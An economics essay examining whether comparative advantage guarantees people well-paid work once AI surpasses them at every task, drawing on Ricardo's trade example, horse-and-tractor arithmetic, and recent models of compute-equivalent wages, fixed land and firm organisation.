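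Working horses in England lost much of their support as village blacksmiths retired. Instant photography nearly disappeared in the same way. Polaroid stopped making instant film in 2008, although millions of working cameras still existed and were useless without it. A Dutch firm set out to revive the film using machines from one of Polaroid's last factories, but some of the original chemicals were no longer available, so the firm had to develop new ones.

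### Which niches last?

Some old technologies keep a niche only because the new one can't match everything they do at a lower price. If it could, a hospital would give up its pagers, and a mower manufacturer would give up carburettors. Such performance niches can last a long time if the advantage comes from something that is hard to change, such as a mountain path too narrow for vehicles, but anyone relying on them is assuming that engineers won't close the gap.

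Someone who buys a mechanical watch has already turned down a cheaper and more accurate quartz one, so better quartz watches are unlikely to change their mind. The niche depends on buyers who want the old thing itself. Some products also have buyers who only want a quality that a new technology could reproduce. A person who likes the sound of vinyl might accept a digital recording that reproduced it perfectly, while a collector who wants the record and its sleeve would not.

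When buyers want the old product for its own sake, its niche is protected from better machines but not from changes in taste. Each generation has to acquire the preference again, and a product that mainly signals status can lose its appeal if too many people own one. Buyers also need a way to recognise the genuine product, which is why labels such as Harris Tweed and Swiss Made matter. Customers who prefer work done by a person likewise need a way to tell that a person did it.

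Either kind of niche needs buyers who together spend enough to cover the cost of parts and training, and new buyers to replace those who die or lose interest. A niche that meets these conditions can keep a technique alive indefinitely, but its workers' pay depends on how many other people can do the same job. A Swiss watchmaker has years of training and sells to customers who will pay thousands of dollars for a watch. The gamchha weavers of Bankura also have a niche, but they earn less because far more people can weave a cotton towel.

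## Does comparative advantage guarantee people work beside better machines?

An old technique keeps a niche only if some buyers still choose it, but the argument from comparative advantage doesn't seem to depend on such buyers. According to this argument, people will have jobs even if machines do every job better, because it pays to use the machines where their lead is greatest and leave other jobs to people.

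A producer has an absolute advantage in something if they can make more of it than someone else with the same time or resources. They have a comparative advantage if they can make it at a lower opportunity cost, meaning they give up less of the best alternative. Machines could have an absolute advantage in everything, but not a comparative advantage, because if they give up less than people do to make one thing, they must give up more to make another.

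### Ricardo's cloth and wine

The economist David Ricardo gave the classic example in 1817 in *On Foreign Trade*, a chapter of his main book. He supposed that a certain quantity of cloth takes 100 men a year to make in England and 90 in Portugal, and that a certain quantity of wine takes 120 in England and 80 in Portugal. Calling each of these quantities a unit, the opportunity costs are:

| | Men per unit of cloth | Men per unit of wine | Wine given up per unit of cloth | Cloth given up per unit of wine |
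|---|---|---|---|---|
| England | 100 | 120 | 0.83 | 1.20 |
| Portugal | 90 | 80 | 1.13 | 0.89 |

Portugal has an absolute advantage in both wine and cloth, but England gives up less wine for each unit of cloth it makes, so England has the comparative advantage in cloth.

Suppose each country wants one unit of each good. Without trade, England needs 220 men and Portugal needs 170. If England instead makes two units of cloth, Portugal makes two of wine, and they swap one for one, England needs 200 men and Portugal 160. Both countries gain at any price between 0.83 and 1.13 units of wine per unit of cloth, and the price determines how they share the gain.

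If the Portuguese became ten times as productive at both, they would need 9 men for cloth and 8 for wine. They would still give up 1.13 units of wine to make a unit of cloth, and England could still gain by trading with them. However large Portugal's lead becomes, England keeps its comparative advantage in cloth as long as that lead is bigger in wine.

Ricardo applied the same reasoning to individuals. If one man is a fifth better than another at making hats and a third better at making shoes, he should make shoes and leave the hats to the other man.

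### From wine to AI

The economics writer Noah Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, applied this idea to a future in which AI is better than people at every task. His argument can be set out in six steps:

1. At any given time, the world has a finite amount of compute, the computing capacity that AI systems need in order to work.
2. Compute that runs one job can't run another at the same time, so using it has an opportunity cost.
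3. People can work without using any compute.
4. AI's lead over people is bigger in some jobs than in others.
5. Total output is therefore highest if AI does the jobs where its lead is biggest and people do some of the rest.
6. Employers will therefore pay people to do those jobs.

Smith compares AI to a venture capitalist who types faster than his secretary. The venture capitalist still hires the secretary, because typing would take time away from making deals.

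His main example, which he kept when he reposted *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* in 2026, compares using AI as a doctor with using it as an engineer. Suppose an AI doctor needs one unit of compute for an hour's appointment and produces $1,000 of value, while a human doctor produces $200. The same compute would produce $2,000 if the AI worked as an electrical engineer. Using it for the appointment means giving up $2,000 to get $1,000, so the human should see the patient even though the AI would produce five times as much value as a doctor.

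The human doctor's job depends on compute having that $2,000 alternative use. Suppose compute becomes so plentiful that its best remaining use is worth $900, and its price falls to that level. A patient can then gain $100 by paying $900 for an AI appointment worth $1,000. The human's appointment is worth only $200, so she can charge at most $100 to match that gain. If the price of compute falls to $800, she would have to work for nothing. She may have a better option in another job, but we can't tell from her comparative advantage alone what that job would pay.

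Some people object to Smith that compute will become extremely cheap. He replies that more AI makes society richer, which increases demand for AI and raises the opportunity cost of using it on anything but its best uses. He is right that compute can't become free while people still have valuable uses for more of it. But its price could still fall a long way, because growing supply pushes it down even as growing demand pushes it up.

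AI's lead over people will probably vary from job to job. Smith says that everyone always has a comparative advantage in something, which is true unless the lead is exactly the same in every job. Tabarrok (2025), in *What About The Horses?*, explains that AI would be a perfect substitute for human labour only if it replaced the same number of people in every kind of work. He thinks this unlikely, because computers multiply ten-digit numbers easily but have much more trouble moving around a room. Even if AI did replace exactly ten people in every job, a person's work would still be worth a tenth as much as the AI's. The doubtful steps in the argument concern the supply of compute and pay.

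### What keeps AI scarce?

The venture capitalist needs a secretary because there is only one of him. If he could make a copy of himself for less than the secretary's salary, he would have the copy do the typing. Companies can run as many copies of an AI system as their compute allows.

In his 2026 repost, Smith wrote that most readers had taken him to mean that people would definitely have plentiful, well-paid jobs however good AI became. He had claimed only that this was possible, partly because AI could face limits that don't apply to people, such as a shortage of compute or restrictions on the energy and land that data centres can use. He thinks the economic danger is that AI will take so much energy and land that people don't have enough to live on, and he wants laws to prevent this.

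Smith's argument depends on a limit to something that only AI uses, and people use energy too. Suppose there are 100 units of energy, each of which can either support a worker who produces £10 of goods a day or run AI that produces £50. If there are only enough chips to use 40 units, the other 60 can support workers. If there are enough chips to use all 100, AI companies can outbid workers for every unit, because they can pay up to £50 and a worker can pay at most £10. Comparative advantage doesn't help the workers in that case, because the energy has no more valuable use than running AI.

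The blogger Steve Newman pressed Smith on this by email in March 2024. In *Conversation with Noah Smith*, Newman asks why someone who cared only about producing more wealth would spend resources on feeding and housing workers instead of building more chip factories. Smith had cited Rock's Law, which holds that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. Newman replied that the world could still build more factories, using older designs if the newest became too expensive, and Smith agreed. Smith said that whether it would make sense to keep turning more energy into compute was a question about technology.

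The two men agreed on most other points. People would have plenty of work if either nature or the law limited the growth of AI. If there were no such limit and AI could replace every human skill, many people could become very poor unless governments shared out the wealth. Newman didn't expect a serious natural limit.

A May 2026 article on Econlib, an economics website, offers more hope that natural limits will constrain AI. It reports that the cost of running an AI system as good as GPT-3.5 fell 280-fold between 2022 and 2024, but argues that chip components are approaching the size of atoms. Transistor gates are now about 48 nanometres apart, and the smallest possible gate is about 0.34 nanometres long. The article concludes that chips can become only about 140 times denser. But 140 is a ratio of lengths, and density on a flat surface would rise by the square of that ratio, about 20,000.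 The ratio also compares the distance between gates with the length of one gate, so neither figure is a reliable limit. Even a reliable limit on how much computing fits on one chip wouldn't limit how many chips people can make.

### How far would wages have to fall?

In November 2026, Hendrickson, in *Is AI Taking All the Jobs?*, gave a formula for which jobs people would do. Let *w* be the hourly wage, *c* the price of a unit of compute, *L(j)* the amount of task *j* a person does in an hour, and *A(j)* the amount AI does with one unit of compute. People do the task when

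w / L(j) < c / A(j)

The left side is the cost of getting a unit of the task done by a person, and the right side is the cost of getting it done by AI. To see what this means for pay, suppose compute costs £20 a unit, and measure each task by what a person can do in an hour:

| Task | Hours of human work AI does per unit of compute | AI's cost for an hour of human work |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | 100 | £0.20 |
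| Bookkeeping | 20 | £1 |
| Gardening | 4 | £5 |

If people earn £15 an hour, employers use AI for all three tasks. Once the wage drops below £5, gardeners are cheaper than AI, so employers hire people again. Hendrickson argues that this kind of adjustment will happen by itself. As AI improves, demand for labour falls and demand for compute rises, so wages fall relative to the price of compute until people have a comparative advantage in some tasks.

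Hendrickson notes that the rising price of compute is part of what supports wages. If it doubled to £40, gardeners could earn up to £10. If AI became twice as productive and compute stayed at £20, they could earn at most £2.50. Wages also depend on how much gardening there is to do. Once there are enough gardeners, other people with the same skills would have to keep books for less than £1 an hour, and competition from them would lower gardeners' pay too. He expects new tasks to appear, partly because cheap labour encourages people to find uses for it.

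The formula sets an upper limit on wages but no lower one. Suppose a person needs £6 for every hour worked to cover food, rent and other upkeep. A gardener who earns £4.50 has a job but can't live on it. For a job to support the person who does it, the wage must satisfy

upkeep ≤ w < c × L(j) / A(j)

With compute at £20, no wage meets this condition in any of the three tasks. Hendrickson recognises the problem and says comparative advantage is not much to rely on if everyone lives at subsistence. A minimum wage of £8 wouldn't solve it, because employers would go back to using AI for the gardening.

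### Would a comparative advantage save a horse?

Suppose that in a day a horse can plough 1 acre or move 5 ton-miles of freight (one ton-mile is one ton moved one mile), and a tractor can plough 5 acres or move 50 ton-miles. The tractor is better at both, but the horse has the comparative advantage in ploughing because it gives up only 5 ton-miles of freight for each acre it ploughs, while the tractor gives up 10.

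A farmer who owns one horse and one tractor has 3 acres to plough every day and can sell any spare haulage. Without the horse, ploughing takes the tractor three fifths of the day and leaves time to haul 20 ton-miles. If the horse ploughs one of the acres, the tractor needs only two fifths of the day for the other two and can haul 30 ton-miles. The extra 10 ton-miles are twice what the horse could have hauled in the time it spent ploughing.

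The farmer should keep the horse only if those 10 ton-miles are worth more than its upkeep. If upkeep is £4 a day, the result depends on the price of haulage:

| Price per ton-mile | Value of the haulage freed | Left after upkeep |
|---|---|---|
| 60p | £6 | £2 |
| 40p | £4 | Nothing |
| 20p | £2 | A loss of £2 |

The horse has the same comparative advantage in every row. The farmer can use that advantage to decide which job to give the horse, but not whether to keep it.

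A tractor ten times as good at both jobs would not reduce what the horse contributes. It could plough 50 acres or move 500 ton-miles, so each acre the horse ploughed would still free the tractor to move 10 ton-miles. But if many farmers had such tractors, haulage would become much cheaper, and the income from 10 ton-miles might no longer cover the horse's keep. Tabarrok accepts the equivalent point about people. If AI's lead varies between tasks, more AI lets each person produce more, but the price of what they make may fall by more than their output rises.

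The number of horses also matters. Three horses could do all of this farm's ploughing. A fourth would have to haul freight and add only 5 ton-miles, so it would cover its upkeep only if haulage sold for at least 80p. Historically, using a horse also involved other costs, including a driver's wage, which cheaper feed did not reduce.

### What does the theorem guarantee?

The theorem about trade is narrower than the claim that everyone will have work. In *The Gains from International Trade* (1939), Samuelson argued that some trade is better for a country than none. A country that is free to trade can also choose not to, so it should be able to do at least as well as it would alone. The same reasoning applies to any group with its own land and capital.

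Let *a* be the basket of goods that a group makes and consumes on its own, and *p* the prices at which it can trade. If it trades, it makes whichever basket *y* is worth most at those prices. It could still have made *a*, so

p · y ≥ p · a

The group can therefore always get the goods it would have had without trade. In Ricardo's example, England without trade can use 220 men to make one unit of cloth and one of wine. If all 220 make cloth instead, they produce 2.2 units. England can keep one, trade another for a unit of wine, and have 0.2 left over.

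Comparative advantage guarantees only that a group is no worse off trading than it would be alone, so the group can still become poorer than it was the year before. Ricardo described what would happen if the English found a better way to make wine. With his figures, if a unit of English wine took about 89 men instead of 120, the two countries would have the same opportunity costs and no reason to trade. Nothing would have changed in Portugal, but the Portuguese would again need 170 men to get what they had obtained through trade with the work of 160. They would be poorer than when they traded, though no worse off than if they had never traded.

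A community with enough farmland, tools and energy could likewise refuse to deal with the owners of AI and live as it would if AI didn't exist. But most people today would live very badly on what they could produce for themselves.

### Who gets the gains?

The guarantee also covers a group's total income, not each person's. According to an article from INET, an economics research institute, the Stolper–Samuelson theorem showed in 1941 that free trade leaves some people worse off. Economists who favour free trade often answer that the winners gain enough to compensate the losers. Glick and Lozada (2025) object that this equates total gains with social welfare, regardless of who receives them.

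Suppose ten labourers work on a village landowner's farm. They produce 100 sacks of grain a year, of which the landowner takes 40 and each labourer gets 6. A firm with farming robots then offers 130 sacks a year to rent the land, and the landowner accepts. The labourers find other work that pays 2 sacks each:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Landowner | 40 | 130 |
| Ten labourers together | 60 | 20 |
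| Village | 100 | 150 |

The village has gained 50 sacks. The landowner could give each labourer 4 sacks to make up the loss and still be 50 ahead, but the theorem does not imply that he will. If a person needs 5 sacks a year to live, the labourers can no longer support themselves, even though they have jobs and the village is richer than before.

The labourers can't go back to farming, because they never owned the farm. If each had owned a tenth of the land, each would now receive 13 sacks in rent, more than the 10 they could have grown on it, and would be better off however little their labour was worth. The theorem guarantees that owners won't lose by trading, because they can always use what they own themselves. A worker with no assets is guaranteed only that trading won't leave her worse off than she would be alone, with no land, tools or savings.

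The guarantee fails completely for anyone who can't refuse to trade. Horses never had that choice, because farmers owned them and the pasture they grazed on. People own their labour, but a group with land loses its protection if someone more powerful can take the land. An army that conquered Portugal might still find it efficient to have the Portuguese make wine, but it wouldn't have to leave them any better off than before.

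Ricardo also saw that his example depended on English capital staying in England. If owners could easily move it, he wrote, English capitalists and consumers in both countries would gain from having the wine and the cloth made in Portugal. He thought most owners would accept lower profits at home because they distrusted foreign governments and disliked leaving their country. He expected capital to move freely within a country. If profits were higher in Yorkshire than in London, it would quickly move to Yorkshire.

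People and AI would be like London and Yorkshire, which compete for the same capital, rather than England and Portugal. An investor can buy equipment for workers or build another data centre, and will presumably choose whichever earns more. If an employer stops investing in tools, its workers will produce less per hour, which lowers *L(j)* in Hendrickson's formula and the most they can earn.

### The reassuring view

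Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth (2015), in *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth*, use comparative advantage to argue against fears of permanent mass unemployment. They call it "nonsensical" to predict that computers and robots will have both an absolute and a comparative advantage in every activity. They are right by definition, because nothing can have a comparative advantage in everything. They then argue that comparative advantage will very probably leave useful work for most people even when robots are far more capable.

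A useful task may not pay enough to live on, as the horse and the gardener show. Mokyr and colleagues seem to allow for this. They think some workers may need income support and governments may have to provide more people with necessities such as food, housing and health care.

Their historical evidence gives a better reason for optimism. Early nineteenth-century machines could take over only a limited number of human activities, and they created work for mechanics, supervisors and accountants. New products later created whole industries, so a hand weaver's child could become an engineer or a telegraph operator. But these people found work because machines could not yet do it, so their success doesn't show what would happen if machines were better at everything. Mokyr and colleagues also point out that, by many estimates, wages took longer than an average working lifetime to catch up with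 the higher productivity of the Industrial Revolution.

They urge economists to be cautious about predicting the end of work, because even someone as brilliant as Ricardo was "terribly wrong" to think machines would reduce the demand for labour.

### Ricardo's doubts about machinery

Ricardo did not think his own theory of trade protected workers from machines. In 1821 he added a chapter called "On Machinery" to the third edition of *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*. In it he admitted that he had been wrong to think workers would share in the benefits of machinery as other classes did. He had come to believe that replacing workers with machines often harmed the workers badly.

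His example is a capitalist who has £7,000 in buildings and equipment and spends £13,000 a year on wages. The workers produce food and other necessities worth £15,000, which leaves a profit of £2,000. One year he has half of them build a machine instead:

| | Before | Year of building | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | £13,000 | £13,000 | £5,500 |
| Food and necessities produced | £15,000 | £7,500 | £7,500 |
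| New machine | None | £7,500 | None |
| Profit | £2,000 | £2,000 | £2,000 |

After taking his usual profit out of the £7,500 of goods, the capitalist has £5,500 left to pay workers the following year. The wage bill has fallen by 58 per cent and the output of necessities has halved, but his profit hasn't changed. Ricardo asks why the capitalist should care how much is produced in total if his income is no lower. That income may even buy more than before if the machine makes goods cheaper.

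Ricardo gave another example in which horses replaced people. A farmer who employs 100 men might find that the food for 50 of them could support horses that would produce more. He would replace those 50 men with horses, and unless his income grew enough to employ the men as well, some of them would have no work. The horses compete with the men for food, much as Smith fears data centres will compete with people for energy.

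Ricardo did not want to discourage machinery. He said he had imagined a sudden change to make the principle clear, but real inventions came gradually. He also expected machines to make goods cheaper and help capitalists save more, and he thought those savings would eventually pay for more workers. A country that rejected machinery, he argued, would drive its capital abroad and lose even more jobs.

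Ricardo's machinery example holds only under certain conditions. Mokyr and colleagues trace it to his belief that money spent on machines comes out of a fund that would otherwise pay wages, and say he thought the case rather restrictive. Freni and Salvadori (2016), in *Ricardo on Machinery*, use modern production theory to identify two sets of assumptions under which it holds. The example therefore shows that machinery can reduce the demand for labour, but not that it usually does.

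Ricardo had another reason to think that investment in machinery would always create some work. "Machinery cannot be worked without the assistance of men", he wrote, and people also had to build it. AGI that could control robots would be able to operate and build the machinery itself.

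## What would the remaining human work pay?

People could still earn something even if AI could do every job better, because each hour they worked would free compute for other uses. Their wages would depend largely on what else was scarce. In models where production needs only compute and human labour, average wages stay at least as high as before. In models where production also needs land, energy or materials in fixed supply, wages can fall below what a person needs to live.

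### A wage tied to the value of compute

Restrepo (2025), a Yale economist who also advises the AI company Anthropic, sets out the first kind of model in *We Won't be Missed*. He assumes that AI can do any kind of work given enough compute, and that compute is limited at any given time but grows without end. For physical work, "compute" includes the energy that runs the machines.

He divides work into two kinds, bottleneck and supplementary. Bottleneck work must expand for the economy to keep growing, or its price will rise without limit. His examples include feeding people, producing energy, delivering goods and advancing science. Supplementary work can stay the same size without holding anything else back. He suggests arts and crafts, hospitality, the work of judges and perhaps academic economics as examples.

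In this model, AI eventually takes on every kind of bottleneck work, although Ricardo's example might lead us to expect it to take some and leave the rest to people. Suppose AI writes all the software and people grow all the food. Compute keeps growing but the number of farmers doesn't, so software becomes plentiful while food becomes more and more expensive. Eventually an extra meal costs more than the compute that could produce it, so AI starts growing food too.

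The theory of trade allows for this. In Ricardo's example, at least one of the two countries specialises, but the other may not. If Portugal were so large that England couldn't make all the cloth Portugal wanted, Portugal would make both cloth and wine. Each unit of English cloth would then sell for 1.13 units of wine, the amount Portugal gives up to make a unit of cloth itself. England couldn't get a better price, however much Portugal grew.

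A large AI economy sets the price of human work in the same way. Once AI does some of every kind of bottleneck work, an hour of a person's work is worth the compute it saves:

W = A × CEU

Here *A* is the value of what one more unit of compute can produce. *CEU*, short for compute-equivalent units, is the compute AI would need to replace the person in their most compute-intensive task. Suppose an hour of a nurse's paperwork would take 2 units of compute and an hour of her bedside care would take 10. If a unit is worth £3, she should leave the paperwork to AI and care for patients, which pays her compute-equivalent wage of £30 an hour.

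People who do supplementary work that AI does not do earn less than this. If replacing a potter for an hour would take 10 units of compute, nobody will pay him more than £30 for that hour. Restrepo explains that this work has not been automated because so many people are available to do it that their pay is too low to make replacing them worthwhile.

### What would that be in dollars?

The formula allows a rough calculation. Restrepo puts the human brain at 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second in one passage and 10^15 to 10^18 in another. In mid-October 2026, completed rentals of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, cost $2.74 an hour, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). An H100 can do roughly 10^15 operations a second. If AI needed as many operations as a brain to do a person's job, the compute-equivalent wage would be:

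| Operations a second | H100 chips | Hourly wage |
|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | 1 | $2.74 |
| 10^16 | 10 | $27.40 |
| 10^17 | 100 | $274 |
| 10^18 | 1,000 | $2,740 |

A 40-hour week would pay between about $110 and $110,000. The estimates of the brain are far too uncertain to show whether people could live on such a wage.

The price of compute is uncertain too. The average H100 rental price fell from $6.62 an hour in late 2023 to $2.80 in November 2025, according to SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. If the brain does 10^16 operations a second, the wage would have fallen from $66 to $28 in those two years, even though people's skills had not changed. H100 rental prices then rose by 40 per cent as demand for AI surged, according to a different measure in SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. Using the newer B200 chip instead would raise every wage in the table by about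 half. It does a little over twice as many operations a second as the H100, but cost $9.52 an hour in late November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

Today's rental price is only a stand-in for *A*, the value of compute once AI can do all bottleneck work. Today's price depends on what AI can do now and how many chips are available this year. More chips would lower the price, but new uses for them would raise it.

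If better algorithms halve the compute needed for every task, each person's *CEU* halves, but a unit of compute produces twice as much, so *A* doubles and the wage stays the same. If algorithms improve only at nursing, a nurse's *CEU* halves while *A* rises much less, and her wage falls. Her pay therefore depends on how much compute AI needs to do her work compared with the other work it could do.

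### How the labour share can vanish while wages hold up

In Restrepo's model, wages eventually stop growing with the economy. Suppose that everyone's work together is worth 100 units of compute, and that each unit produces £1 of goods:

| Units of compute | Total output | Total wages | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | £200 | £100 | 50% |
| 900 | £1,000 | £100 | 10% |
| 9,900 | £10,000 | £100 | 1% |

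The labour share, the fraction of national income paid for work, falls towards zero even though nobody takes a pay cut. The rest of national income goes to the owners of compute.

Computers could take a while to match the total computing power of human brains. Restrepo uses a 2023 estimate that the world's computers perform about 10^21 operations a second. Eight billion brains would perform 8,000 times as many if each performed 10^15 a second, and 8 million times as many if each performed 10^18. Compute would have to double 13 times to catch up in the first case and 23 times in the second. Restrepo also cites an estimate that it could eventually reach 10^54 operations a second, far more than either case requires.

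A falling labour share need not mean falling wages, even today. *Resolving the automation paradox* estimates that the labour share is too high to maximise wages in the United States and eleven other industrialised countries, so further automation should raise pay. That result depends on competitive markets and constant returns to scale (doubling every input doubles output).

Restrepo needs the same two conditions for his most hopeful result, that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI. Suppose each worker used to produce £100 of goods a day, and wages then fell to £80. A group of workers could set up a zone without AGI and work the old way. Each person who left would produce £100 a day there, while the rest of the economy would lose £80. In a competitive market somebody would already have made that gain, so average wages can't stay below £100.

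The result covers total wages, so some workers can lose as long as others gain at least as much. It also starts from an economy with no compute. In *Discussion*, their published comments on the model, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) point out that moving from today's partial automation to full automation might not benefit workers. They add that wages have historically fallen when automation took over workers' most expert tasks.

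People in the zone also need everything they used before. If that includes land or energy, they must outbid AI companies for it, and Restrepo accepts that his argument then breaks down. He thinks the damage would be limited because AI would help expand the supply of both. Thompson and colleagues are less confident, noting that scarce materials such as rare earths could limit growth whatever AI can do, and that Restrepo's results hold only if AI can replace materials, space and energy as well as labour.

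### A gradual change or a sudden one

How workers fared on the way to AGI would depend on whether compute or algorithms were limiting AI. If AI could already do a job but compute was too scarce to use on it, companies would automate the job gradually. Wages for a given skill might fall for a time while workers moved to other tasks, but they wouldn't drop suddenly.

If compute were plentiful and algorithms were the obstacle, companies would automate each task as soon as AI could do it. Suppose surveyors earn £60 an hour because nobody else can do their work, and the compute to replace one costs £25 an hour. Surveyors might do extremely well while their skill was still scarce, because everything else would be getting cheaper. When AI learned the last of their tasks, their pay would fall to £25 an hour, however high it had been.

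Thompson and colleagues expect a mixture of the two, and warn that compute may not keep growing as fast as the model assumes. Microprocessor performance improved by 52 per cent a year between 1994 and 2003, but by only 4 per cent a year between 2015 and 2018. These figures predate the current boom in AI chips, and algorithms have made up for some of the slowdown. Between 2014 and 2023, better algorithms did as much for language models as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have, while hardware became only 45 times more efficient.

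People may remain cheaper than AI even after it can do their tasks. Thompson and colleagues cite an analysis of jobs that computer vision could already do. It estimated that continuing to employ people in those jobs would make sense for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. These workers' pay might stay close to today's for much of that time.

### Could compute become worthless?

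A compute-equivalent wage is positive only if extra compute is worth something. Restrepo guarantees this by assuming constant returns, which means there is always more work worth doing. Thompson and colleagues question whether that assumption holds for what people want as well as for what they produce. Richer people spend their money differently and may eventually have enough of some goods.

*The Economics of Superabundant AI* (Garicano 2025) shows what could happen if useful work for AI ran out. Before AI can take on a problem, somebody has to define the job, supply the right data and arrange for someone to check the result. Suppose solving a problem is worth £100 and AI alone succeeds 80 per cent of the time, so an attempt is worth £80 on average. If preparing each problem costs £30, up to £50 is left to pay for compute, and entrepreneurs keep preparing problems until all the compute is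 in use. If preparation costs £80 or more, nobody prepares new problems. Once there is more compute than work for it, some of it sits idle and its price falls to zero.

When compute is free, people who know less than the AI are out of work, because the compute they could save is worth nothing. People who know more can still handle the problems the AI fails to solve, but those problems become rarer as AI improves. The income goes to whoever owns the remaining opportunities.

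Garicano argues that this would take three conditions at once: AI that can work without a person, more compute than the available problems can use, and a high cost of preparing new problems. If AI still needed a person for every job, plentiful compute would instead send all the income to workers. He gives radiology as an example. AI beat radiologists on some tests in 2017, but hospitals still needed a person to handle unusual cases and take responsibility, and by 2025 radiologists' pay was at a record high.

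### What happens when land is fixed

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, starts from a standard model of production and adds land:

Y = A × L^a × K^b × W^c

Output *Y* depends on technology *A*, labour *L*, capital *K* and land *W*. (These are not the *A* and *W* of the earlier formula.) The exponents are positive and add up to 1, so doubling labour, capital and land would double output. But investment cannot double the supply of land, which here stands for any essential resource in fixed supply.

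If AI can fully replace workers, adding AI is like adding people to the labour force. The wage is the extra output from one more worker, which in this model works out as

wage = a × Y / L

If labour and capital both grow *n*-fold while land and technology stay the same, output grows by less than *n*, and the wage is multiplied by n^(−c). The table uses invented exponents of 0.6 for labour, 0.3 for capital and 0.1 for land:

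| Increase in labour, including AI | Wage if capital doesn't grow | Wage if capital grows equally | Technology needed to offset the second fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 40% of its old level | 79% | 1.3 times better |
| 1,000-fold | 6% | 50% | 2 times better |
| 1,000,000-fold | 0.4% | 25% | 4 times better |

A shortage of capital would therefore lead to low wages more quickly. Barnett notes that the world's supply of compute doubles every few years, while doubling the American railway network would be an enormous project, slowed by permits. AI workers could multiply much faster than the factories and roads they need. But AI could also speed up construction, so the first column of wages is an extreme case.

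Fixed land lowers wages much more slowly in this example, and fairly modest technical progress is enough to offset the effect. Barnett thinks progress could keep wages up for many years after AGI, but not for ever, because technology has physical limits. Productivity growth of just 1 per cent a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slows, adding more AI would keep lowering wages.

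That limit may be extremely distant, but land could become a problem sooner than the table suggests. The formula assumes that landowners always receive 10 per cent of output. If other inputs were poor substitutes for land, their share would rise as land became scarcer, and wages would fall faster.

Before the Industrial Revolution, population growth often pushed wages down towards subsistence, but they couldn't stay below it because starvation reduced the number of workers, which raised wages for the rest. In Barnett's model, human deaths wouldn't raise wages, because AI could replace the missing workers. The lowest possible wage would then depend on the cost of running an AI, which might need much less energy than a person to do the same work.

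Barnett guesses that there is about a 1 in 3 chance of wages falling below subsistence by 2045 and a 2 in 3 chance by 2125. These numbers are his own judgement, not results from the model, and they allow for laws that protect workers, a preference for hiring people and reluctance to trust AI with management or government.

### Does the economy really have diminishing returns?

The two models disagree because they differ on whether returns stay constant as AI multiplies. Trammell (2025), in *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*, argues that economic theory alone can't determine whether wages would rise or fall. With constant returns, adding robots is like adding people to a country that also builds enough tools and factories for them. Output grows, but there is no particular reason for wages to fall. If robots take a lot of capital to build, wages can rise, because more of the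 new wealth goes into equipment that helps workers.

With diminishing returns and robots that perfectly replace people, wages do fall, because each worker has fewer natural resources to work with. Trammell considers constant returns a reasonable approximation as long as the economy doesn't change too much, since only a small share of output currently pays for natural resources. That supports the hopeful view for the early years of AGI, but much less so for an economy with a million times as many workers.

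Wages could also fall without any shortage of land. Investors can put capital into tools for workers or into machines that need no workers. If the machines become more profitable, investors will stop replacing workers' tools until the remaining ones earn an equally high return. In a simple version of Trammell's model, where workers and their tools each receive half of what they produce together, doubling the productivity of the automatic machines cuts the tools per worker by three quarters and halves the wage. Better tools can make up for this only if they improve fast enough.

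This weakens the argument about a zone without AGI. Its members would need tools as well as labour, and unless they owned the tools, they would have to pay investors as much as those tools could earn elsewhere.

### Who could earn more than the minimum?

*Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), from Google DeepMind, models how pay would differ between workers in a small economy of six coders, six writers and two coordinators. Coders score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and writers score the reverse. Coordinators score 1 at both but help everyone else work together. A company needs both skills, so coders and writers produce far more together than apart.

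Everyone has an outside option worth 0.25, which is what they get if they don't take a job. Running one copy of an AI costs 1. The model gives these wages:

| | Coders and writers | Coordinators |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 4.15 | 2.41 |
| AI about as capable as the average person | 2.90 | 1.30 |
| AI better than everyone at coding and writing, but not at coordinating | 0.39 | 0.48 |

Everybody keeps a job in all three rows and earns more than their outside option. But by the last row, coders and writers have lost 91 per cent of their original pay and coordinators 80 per cent, losses that employment figures alone would not show.

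Coordinators earn the higher wage because they make teams of AI more productive. Once AI can coordinate well enough for companies to keep gaining as they grow, some or all coordinators lose their jobs. In a small market, coders and writers still have work even alongside AI that is better than everyone at everything, because their wages are low enough to compete with the cost of compute. Imas and colleagues don't consider what would happen if that AI kept improving.

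In this model, workers earn more than their outside option only while their skill is scarce enough that everyone who has it is employed. AI makes many skills less scarce because companies can copy it. In a version with one type of worker, people have no jobs at all when

q + (k − k_AI) × ln(1 + m) ≤ u / r

Here *q* is how much a person produces in their best task compared with AI, *k* and *k_AI* measure how well the person and AI coordinate, and *m* is the best size for a company staffed only by AI. *u* is the outside option, and *r* is the cost of running one AI. The second term is larger in big companies because they have more to coordinate.

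In one of the paper's examples, AI is twice as productive as people at every task, so *q* is 0.5. The outside option is 0.6, an AI costs 1, and people score 0.95 for coordination. When AI scores 0.8 for coordination, the left side is about 0.64 and people still have work, but when AI scores 0.9, the left side falls to 0.58 and they don't. People lose their jobs when AI reaches about 0.88, even though they are still better at coordination. Being better than AI at something therefore keeps people employed only if the advantage is worth what they need to be paid.

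Whether jobs disappear gradually or all at once also depends on how companies are organised. If people and AI work in the same company, AI can replace people gradually. But if some companies employ only people and others use only AI, a small improvement in AI can close all the human-only companies at once. In one example, all twelve coders and writers have jobs until AI's coordination score reaches about 0.85, when they all lose them.

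Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that pay for work whose results are easy to measure will fall towards the cost of compute, however prestigious the work is. They expect higher pay to go to people who check AI's work and accept legal responsibility for it. They warn against using AI to do the checking, since the second system may miss the same mistakes as the first.

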